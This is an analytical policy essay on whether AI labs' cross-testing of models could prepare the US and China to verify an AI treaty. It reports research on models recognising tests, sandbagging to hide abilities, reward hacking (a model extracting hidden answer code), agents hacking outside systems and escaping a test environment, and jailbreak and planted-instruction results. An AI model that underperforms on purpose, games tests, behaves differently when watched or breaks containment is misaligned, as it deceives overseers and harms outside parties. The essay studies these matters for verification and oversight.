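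Musk wants rivals to have that kind of influence, though through publicity and lawsuits. In July 2026 he told The Economist that the leading companies should at least hold a call about safety every few weeks, with government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he proposed that each company give its rivals early API access to a model it planned to release, so that they could run their own tests for dangers such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, or deliberate deception. If the developer didn't fix a fault, the rivals could warn the public, which would expose the developer to legal claims. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) gives the fullest account of this proposal.

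Musk's proposal covers unreleased models, which the draft contract avoided. It would include his company xAI, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese firms, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. The article added that xAI's rivals had not accepted. Musk guessed that China would probably agree, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*.

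A company that can raise the alarm about a rival has a reason to do so too often. If a false warning delays a competitor by a month, the accuser gains a month of sales. Musk's scheme has no referee to separate honest warnings from self-serving ones, and inspectors under a treaty would face the same temptation with much more at stake. Running the scheme for a year would at least show how often companies raise false alarms about each other.

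### Who decides what gets published

Altman has preferred another of Amodei's ideas, independent evaluators who work inside each company. In September 2026 Amodei said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October, two people familiar with the talks with evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

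Both companies dispute part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over full texts, but that it redacts confidential information and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

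The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. The hardest facts to handle are both secret and important for judging a model's danger. The amount of computing power behind a model's gains might be one, since both rivals and anyone checking a limit on training would want to know it. A West German chemical plant avoided disputes over such facts during a trial inspection in 1989 by sorting information into categories on an earlier visit. AI companies could draw up the same kind of list, which would be more useful to a treaty than most test scores.

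An investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research shows how consent can affect a report. The investigators had planned to spend two days on it but needed three visits, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the investigators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from the redactions, and they praised the access they eventually got.

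They also admitted worrying that the report might deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and said this had influenced how they wrote and redacted it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, was blunter, telling Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "they know that it comes at a cost". Inspectors with a legal right of entry would worry less about this, although even the IAEA has to consider its future access.

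More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The one-page accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September also calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it.

### What government institutes have tested together

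American and British government institutes tested models together before the companies did. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December 2024. They tested the models' abilities in biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development. These tests are closer to what a red line would require than most of the companies' tests in 2025.

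On a public set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best earlier model used for comparison solved 14 (35%). A few lucky or unlucky runs could account for much of that difference. Still, two governments had examined a private company's unreleased model and published a joint account of it. The two governments are close allies, and the companies had volunteered.

The wider network of institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not join. The network has since replaced "AI safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". It held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

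| Date | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, sticking to a supplied text, and several languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Singapore |
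| July 2025 | Models acting as agents, with open and closed weights, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack | Singapore for leaks and fraud, United Kingdom for cyberattack |

The network did not list the United States as a participant in either of the 2025 exercises. Mostly other countries would therefore have shaped any American–Chinese protocol that grew out of this work, which might make it easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

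The February exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Both a language model and human readers judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others, and the model's judgments matched the human readers' more closely in some cases than in others. This is the same as OpenAI's grader problem, but harder to catch because few testers can read all ten languages. An agreement between the United States and China would have to specify the languages of a test as well as the number of runs, and each side would need people who could check the other's grading.

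The exercise is weaker evidence of how much two teams' results differ on the same test. Institutes worked in different languages, so a difference between two institutes' results could come from the language, the translation or the tester. To separate these causes, at least two teams would have to run the same prompts on the same model in the same language.

By July the institutes had decided to focus on learning how to test agents, which are harder to test than chat models because they take many steps and use tools. The models' scores were secondary. This focus makes the exercise more useful as preparation for verifying a treaty, since a treaty body will still need agreed procedures long after the scores of 2025 models stop mattering. The institutes also used public benchmarks, so they had no test questions of their own to protect from a host, and the open-weight models had no host.

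### Testing Chinese models without asking

The United States has tested Chinese models on its own. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

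DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own machines without needing permission. This avoids several problems in the company exercises, because the tester can run as many tests as it likes and knows exactly which weights it is testing, and a provider that recognises the tester cannot doctor the answers. But DeepSeek had no chance to point out a badly configured setting before publication, as Anthropic and OpenAI could for each other.

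The evaluation also compared national industries, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese officials had little reason to accept the scores as neutral evidence. If the United States and China exchanged protocols and then both used the method on the same models, the exercise would come close to The Wire China's proposal.

No American and Chinese developers have publicly reported testing each other's models by agreement. The closest things to this are Musk's proposal and one-sided tests like CAISI's. Anyone can download many of the strongest Chinese models, so an American team could often test them thoroughly without asking, but a Chinese team would need an American company's consent to do the same with its best model, because most of the strongest American models run only on their owners' servers. In a mutual exercise, American companies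 would therefore get most of the practice in hosting foreign visitors, and they also have the most to lose from hosting them.

### When a test reaches outside systems

Two companies that test each other's agents can also harm others. SBS reported that unreleased OpenAI agents spent four days in July 2026 hacking into Hugging Face, other companies and OpenAI's own systems. AzerNEWS described a model escaping a secure test environment and an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Musk called a security test attributed to OpenAI, which used thousands of agents, somewhat reckless.

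The 2025 exercise barely had to deal with this. In Anthropic's main audit, the auditing model made up the replies to the tested model's commands, so a command to send an email sent nothing. Tests of real hacking skill need real computers to attack, and the models of 2026 are much better at hacking.

In a cross-test through an API, the weights stay on the host's servers, but the model's commands run on the visitors' machines, so a model that breaks out does so from the visitors' network. Each side could then blame the other, because the host built the model and relaxed its filters, while the visitors built the containment. This could be dangerous between an American and a Chinese company. If an American model escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and attacked a hospital in Ohio, it would look like a Chinese attack to American investigators.

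Any protocol meant for a treaty needs containment rules as well as scoring rules. The test machines should have no internet access, or be able to reach only a short list of addresses that both sides have approved, and either side should be able to stop a run. The two sides would have to agree on who warns an outside victim and how fast, and keep a log that neither can edit. Some of this would also give states practice in handling other AI incidents, because an alert about a test that has gone wrong needs the same contacts and speed as any other AI incident alert. The two companies could rehearse these procedures without either one losing, since neither wants its model loose on the other's network.

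### What each exercise left behind

| Exercise | What a treaty body could reuse | What the participants never had to face |
|---|---|---|
| American and British institutes, 2024 | A precedent for two governments testing one unreleased model for dangerous abilities | A developer who refused, or a government that distrusted the other |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Published tests, a record of faulty graders and scaffolds, and the habit of exchanging results first | Unreleased models, a limit with penalties, or a host trying to deceive them |
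| Draft contract, 2026 | Terms on access and data, if the companies release them | Any test at all, as far as the public knows |
| Network of institutes, 2024–25 | Translated prompts, shared methods for testing agents, and a standing group of officials | China as a participant, or a rival state's secret model |
| American tests of DeepSeek, 2025 | A way of testing open-weight models without the developer's help | A host with secrets, or a developer entitled to reply before publication |
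| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | Experience of finding gaps in a host's records and of disclosing redactions | A right to demand what was missing |

None of the six tests required participants to look for undeclared activity. The DeepSeek tests are the only ones that involved both the United States and China, and the two sides had no contact.

Someone also needs to collect the entries in the middle column. In the United States it is unclear who would, so an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic with a tested protocol to hand over would have no obvious office to send it to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine bodies with some part in governing frontier AI, from CAISI to the Treasury and the State Department, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions, or talks with China on reducing risk. An executive order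 of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. China has a similar problem among its own ministries.

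## Experiments on whether testers can catch a developer or model hiding something

No host is known to have tried to deceive the testers in the joint tests held so far. In 2025 and 2026 researchers ran small experiments with models that held back on purpose and with services that swapped one model for another. Because the researchers knew which models were holding back and which had been swapped, they could count how often testers detected it.

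### Whether models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. The early evidence came from models' written reasoning. In 2025 Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about tests in up to a third of the runs meant to provoke scheming, and Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts both findings and notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing.

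They therefore asked 12 models directly, using transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real use, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the test the more test-like score about 89% of the time. The two weakest models do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Larger models also seem to recognise tests better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that internal signs of recognition grew with size along a regular curve across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters.

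Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because asking the question suggests to the model that it may be in a test. The figures are an upper limit only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise, within limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. They copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and compared the results with logs of their own staff using the real product. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time and most did worse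 than chance, but every model still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests.

The team found no sabotage, but it warned that a model might hold off until it was confident that it wouldn't be caught. When the models could reason first, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, against 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the team asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better at telling tests from real work. An inspector who counted only the models' remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

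*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal states of all six open-weight models it studied differed to some degree between test prompts and real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of this difference, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model commented on the tests so often that the evaluator thought the results were unreliable.

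Recognising a test does harm only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is less worrying. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as finding "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour when it suppressed the model's internal representation of a test. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Opus 4.8, though it called the trend worth watching. Anthropic made both measurements on its own models, and an outside tester with only API access could not have made them.

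*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to show a particular behaviour when it believed it was in a test. Adding one sentence to say that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the behaviour. Inspectors would therefore need to see and control every instruction the model receives. API access doesn't guarantee that, because the host can add instructions on its own servers.

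More access would help most, because inspectors with the weights could suppress the signal themselves and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. Repeated joint tests would also help if hosts gave visitors real usage logs, stripped of customers' details, to model their tests on. But a request for help with a nerve agent will look like a test however good the logs are. Souly and colleagues reasonably argue that if a real request of that kind would look just as suspicious to the model, the test is still evidence about real use.

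### Whether testers find a model that holds back

Sandbagging is harder to study because a low score looks the same whether a model can't do a task or is underperforming on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, avoided this problem by making the models themselves. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged under certain conditions, and three were honest but had odd habits of speech or structure. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging, with access to the weights of all five and, for comparison, a weaker model they knew to be honest.

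The testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal states, but not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% sure that each honest model was sandbagging, and the only model they described as fit to deploy was in fact sandbagging. One honest model was essentially a copy of the comparison model, made to look larger than it was. The testers had expected a larger model to do better, and put the chance that this one was sandbagging at 95%.

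The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training one sandbagging model on a single worked solution to a test question raised its scores so much that they identified it. They also correctly cleared one honest model. But they lost confidence in their earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagging model, and ended with two of five verdicts right, below the 2.5 that coin tosses would have averaged.

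The testers ran out of time to train the second sandbagger on the task where it was holding back. When the researchers did this afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, enough to reveal the sandbagging. The increase overstated the deception, since the model had been hiding only about 13 points.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, had much better results with only API access, on an easier problem. They used the answers of 192 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in eight safety benchmarks. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones then looks suspicious. They set the detection threshold so that the method would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, and tried it on models they had instructed to appear safer than usual during the test.

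| Testers' access and method | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, practice round on simpler models, 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, weights but no training, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, training allowed, 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, API only, sandbagging on selected questions | 90–97% | 10% |
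| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, API only, sandbagging on every question | 35% | 10% |

The last row shows that the exam-paper method is weak against a model that holds back evenly, because it just looks like a different model. Comparing the model's score with its own earlier score caught 84% of these cases, and using both checks caught 94–97% of all sandbagging. This supports repeated joint testing, because inspectors can make the comparison only if somebody has tested the model before. The comparison would fail if the model had held back from the first joint test onwards, because the earlier score would be false too.

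Even a 10% false-alarm rate is high for accusing a state. Suppose inspectors check 100 models, five of which are sandbagging on selected questions. At a 90% detection rate, they would flag four or five of the sandbagging models and nine or ten honest ones, so about two in three accusations would be false. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard the 10% rate as a choice about how many honest models an auditor is willing to re-examine, and a flag is better used to prompt a re-examination than an accusation.

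Both studies have limits that matter for a treaty. Taylor and colleagues had ten models and one team of testers across both rounds, too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and both sandbagging models in the final round came from the same original model. The scoring rules also rewarded certainty, so the testers probably overstated their confidence. But the testers' opponents had deliberately trained the models to deceive them, as a dishonest state would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only prompted models and did not show that their checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

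Testers can't reliably detect sandbagging by asking the model about it. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several models, including some that nobody had trained to sandbag, 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of the questions, and a smaller Llama model on six.

The most useful result for a treaty may be that removing sandbagging was easier than proving it. In the game at the AI Security Institute, training on one correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, counting work done after the game. It didn't show which models had been sandbagging, because it sometimes raised honest models' scores by 10 points as well. To enforce a red line on ability, however, inspectors would only have to find out what a model can do after a little training, not why it failed earlier. Negotiators would have to agree on how much training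 to allow, or the host could say that the inspectors had taught the model the forbidden skill.

That would take deeper access than a cross-test through an API normally gives. Practice would show how long the work takes, which matters because the testers in the game failed partly for lack of time. But it would not prepare them for a kind of sandbagging they had never seen. The testers in the game did fairly well against the simpler models in the practice round and then lost badly.

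### Whether the tested model is the model in use

A developer could also pass an honest test with a model that it doesn't deploy. Most research on this concerns a smaller fraud, in which a company charges customers for one model but answers some requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem for a customer who can't see the weights or the provider's machines, and tests several detection methods against providers that substitute models at random or evade benchmarks.

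The company TokenRhythm Technologies reports a newer method in *API-TAIL* (2026). The tester sends ordinary prompts and measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. An honest provider's settings, such as how much randomness to allow, make all the replies slightly more or less surprising. A substitute model produces some replies that remain unusually surprising after the tester corrects for the settings. The tester counts these replies and raises an alarm if there are too many.

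With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for any of 26 honest services. When a provider replaced one reply in ten, the method caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings that the company tried. When the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, the method caught it under typical users' settings 69% of the time if the old version came from one provider, but 0% of the time if it came from the developer's own platform. Replacing a quarter of the replies with the version from the developer's platform raised that rate only to 7%.

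A treaty inspector would often face something close to that hard case, because a state might want to hide a version of the declared model with its safeguards trained away, which would write much like the original. None of TokenRhythm's six substitutes was of this kind. An honest state could also fail such a test. The developer's own service passed only after the researchers allowed for an unusual setting it used, and an inspector who didn't know about the setting might have accused the developer of serving a fake.

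The method requires the advertised model's weights to calculate what that model would have written, and outsiders don't have the weights of most of the strongest American models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only a record of earlier answers. They collected new answers from 16 services to 500 chosen questions, matched them against the records, and identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They also correctly treated two services that seemed to run the same model as the same. But they say this establishes "behavioral continuity rather than the identity of the underlying weights".

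Joint tests could build up such records. If each exercise left its questions and the model's answers with a trusted third party, later inspectors could check whether the declared model still behaved the same way. The host should not see which questions the inspectors would repeat. With deeper access, inspectors could compare the weights themselves inside the kind of sealed computing environment that Baker and colleagues describe. They would then hardly need statistics. Neither approach would find a model that the state had not declared.

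### Whether two testers get the same answer

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one team's result can change without new data. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that, for this test, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning.

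The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could score such runs in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
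| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a treaty had limited models to a 24-hour time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied under METR's usual rule and broken the limit under the other two. METR called none of the numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond others based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. A rival government would be slow to accept either as evidence.

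The spread is wide partly because there are few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, but only 31 of the 228 tasks would have taken a person eight hours or more, so leaving out a few cheating runs removes much of the evidence for the longest tasks. Estimates for weaker models were also uncertain, though less so. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

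Scores also depend on wording. METR thinks its prompts and task instructions affect how often a model cheats. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Questions that worked well for one company's model could be close to useless for another's. In the sandbagging game, prompts with no connection to the task, including Bible verses, sometimes raised honest models' scores, and the testers never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

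Cross-testing could reduce this kind of disagreement more than any other problem in these experiments, because two teams could add a rule on cheating to their protocol. But new models will find ways to cheat that no protocol lists, and someone will have to decide how to treat each one after the scores are in, when both governments know which decision favors them. Giving testers more access would help less than a rule. METR already had the model's raw reasoning, and the three estimates differ because people can reasonably disagree about what a cheating run shows.

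Confidentiality is another obstacle to treating such a report as a legal finding. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and says that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

### Whether a rival would have to accept a finding

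Current methods could support one kind of finding, that a model did something forbidden and the host's own staff reproduced the result. Sandbagging and evaluation awareness can hide a model's abilities, but they can't enable it to write a working exploit that is beyond those abilities. The accused state could still claim that the model had cheated, so experts from both sides would have to check the exploit itself as well as the score. If the inspectors had trained the model before testing it, the state could claim that they had taught it the skill. The inspectors could respond by giving the same training to a model that both sides agreed was harmless and showing that it still failed.

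A finding that a model had crossed a numerical limit would hold up only if the result was far over the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded a four-hour limit under every scoring method, and even the lowest interval starts at five hours. For a result near the limit, the finding would depend on the scoring method, and each side would have a reasonable argument.

An accusation of concealment would fail today. The accused government could point out that experienced testers with full access to the weights had been 95% sure that a model was holding back when it was, in effect, their own reference copy. Evidence this weak could still justify a further step. A treaty might let inspectors who find a suspicious pattern of scores train the model on a few worked examples, on the host's machines and with the host watching. Refusing would breach the treaty, and anyone could check whether a state had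 refused, so the inspectors would not need to prove that its model had been holding back.

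## What American and Chinese officials, negotiators and researchers say

A treaty clause that let inspectors train a suspect model would need the consent of both governments. By 20 November 2026, the United States and China had publicly agreed to hold talks on AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. None of these steps would let one country test the other's models, so the evidence on whether states would use the testing methods that companies practise comes mostly from officials' and experts' comments on possible next steps.

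### Exchanging methods, testing together and verifying

Suppose an American institute sends a Chinese one its method for measuring whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The method uses 200 tasks, each run ten times with the model's safeguards off. The Chinese institute runs the test on its own and reports that a new Chinese model completes 30% of the tasks. The Americans now know a little about Chinese testing, but they can't tell whether the institute tested the model that the company is about to release or whether it switched the safeguards off. If American testers had been in the room, they could have checked the settings and read the transcripts, and the exercise would have been a joint test. It would be verification only if the two countries had also agreed on a rule, such as a limit of 25%, and were using the score to check compliance with it.

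| Activity | What each side learns about the other's model | Backing by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | How the other side says it tests | Bessent, in a speech |
| Testing together | How the model behaves in runs that both sides watch | A Chinese state media account, as a possibility |
| Verification | Whether the other side is keeping a rule | No announced plan, and no agreed limit on models' abilities to check |

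Exchanging methods would still give officials some practice for a treaty. They would have to agree on what counts as a run and what counts as a success, and some of them might later help draft a treaty's rules. But neither side would host visitors from the other, so neither would learn how to give a rival access to a model without revealing secrets.

### The official record of 2026

The previous round of official talks, in Geneva in 2024, had gone badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who were there said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the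 two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first had little interest in continuing AI talks with China. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, former Biden official Julian Gewirtz attributes its change of mind to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. On 11 May 2026, the Los Angeles Times quoted Aalok Mehta, the director of the Wadhwani AI Center, as saying that American policymakers had "almost no support" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Within the week, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start them. Mehta may have been right about most policymakers, but the two presidents were able to change the policy themselves, so predictions about what the two countries will never accept deserve some caution.

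At their next summit, in Washington in September, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, but they left much undefined. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. The two governments also used different names for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI".

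Bessent gave the clearest official support for work on testing in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement covers unreleased models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025 and their draft contract covered only models on sale. But officials could do all of this by swapping documents.

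Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips. According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not carry out major military operations on its own. The Straits Times' account of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention model testing.

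BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting an agreement on minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. It adds that Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The site is a weak source for a diplomatic text, and Bessent's summary does not include the phrase "minimum guardrails". Right after the meeting, the White House had not yet published an account that could settle the matter, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

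The rule on military decisions is a red line, but safety tests could not help anyone check it. They show what a model can do, or tends to do, when given a task, but they cannot show whether an officer approved an attack. Safety tests could not help check the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons either. To verify either limit, inspectors would have to see how the other side's armed forces make decisions, which a state is very unlikely to show a rival. Cross-testing is therefore almost no preparation for verifying the limits that the two governments have actually accepted.

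### The Chinese commentary on joint testing

On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, proposed joint testing. The post is not a government statement, but *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, describes the account as frequently signaling official thinking. The Chinese text is in ifeng's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease").

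Yuyuan Tantian (2026) mostly attacked Anthropic, repeating an accusation by China's industry ministry that the company's Claude Code could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. It also argued that Washington wants China to accept safety boundaries that American companies helped to define, and set two conditions for talks.

One condition was to separate real security threats from technological competition. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the parties could "jointly test, jointly restrict" (共同测试、共同限制) capabilities that might cause serious harm, while nobody should secretly interfere with ordinary development and commercial use. The parties would have to draw the line together. The other condition was that the United States first prove its rules bind its own companies. The account asked whether Washington should investigate those companies, publish how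 their user-identification systems work, and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict anything.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, quotes the proposal in translation as "joint testing and possible regulation". The Chinese is a little firmer. It applies 可以 ("can" or "may") to both testing and restrictions, so it does not present restrictions as less certain than testing. It also uses 限制 ("limit"), which is narrower than "regulate".

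This is the most encouraging sentence for the rehearsal claim from anyone close to the Chinese government, because it mentions joint testing and a joint limit together. It doesn't specify who would run the tests, on whose models, or who would see the results. The tests might also be used only to set the limit, and not to check later whether the other side respected it. The post portrays Anthropic, one of the two American companies with published experience of cross-testing, as the villain, so Beijing would be unlikely to welcome a protocol with Anthropic's name on it.

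Three weeks later, after Amodei and others had called for slower development, the same account wrote that such people only wanted to slow down whoever was catching up with them, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国* ("Chinese official media: using Anthropic amounts to handing data to the US"). The post does not withdraw the August proposal, which was about dangerous abilities rather than pace, but it shows that the offer came with little goodwill.

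### What former negotiators think feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research institute GovAI, polled two groups before the September summit. The first group had taken part as experts in official American–Chinese dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the second was involved in current Track II talks on AI safety. Both groups rated 12 possible topics for an official dialogue from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that talks would lead to meaningful progress) and once for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

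The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The veterans of official talks gave only two topics a feasibility rating above 50%: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and saw more urgency. Kimmel's percentages are presumably positions on the five-point scale rather than forecasts.

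Neither of the veterans' two topics involves one country testing the other's models for dangerous abilities. Repairing open-source software together would bring technical staff from both countries into contact, and Kimmel notes that it requires close cooperation. But they would be working on code that anyone can read, so neither side would have to protect a secret model.

The order changed when the ratings for feasibility and value were combined. The leading topics were then the use of AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state groups, and, again, nuclear risk. Joint tests of dangerous abilities would bear directly on the weapons and biosecurity topics. But a topic can have a high combined score despite a low chance of success. The veterans gave only two topics more than even odds, so the weapons and biosecurity topics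 must owe part of their high ranking to their value or to the other group's optimism.

The gap between the groups matters for transfer. People in Track II talks know AI safety, and some would presumably welcome a tested protocol. The veterans know what happens when such an idea reaches an official delegation, and they expect less. They may be too pessimistic, since other disputes kept interrupting the dialogues they took part in. Track II participants are biased the other way, because people who doubted the value of talking would probably not take part.

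Kimmel gives examples of what the veterans had seen. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call on the two countries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking if the intent was to give their companies an advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise was short-lived.

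The 2015 promise is a good argument for developing tests before writing rules. If negotiators knew which abilities two teams could measure and agree on, they could avoid wording that no inspector could apply. But a crisis over Taiwan could stop an American–Chinese cross-test as easily as one stopped the climate talks, and a spying scandal ended the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s.

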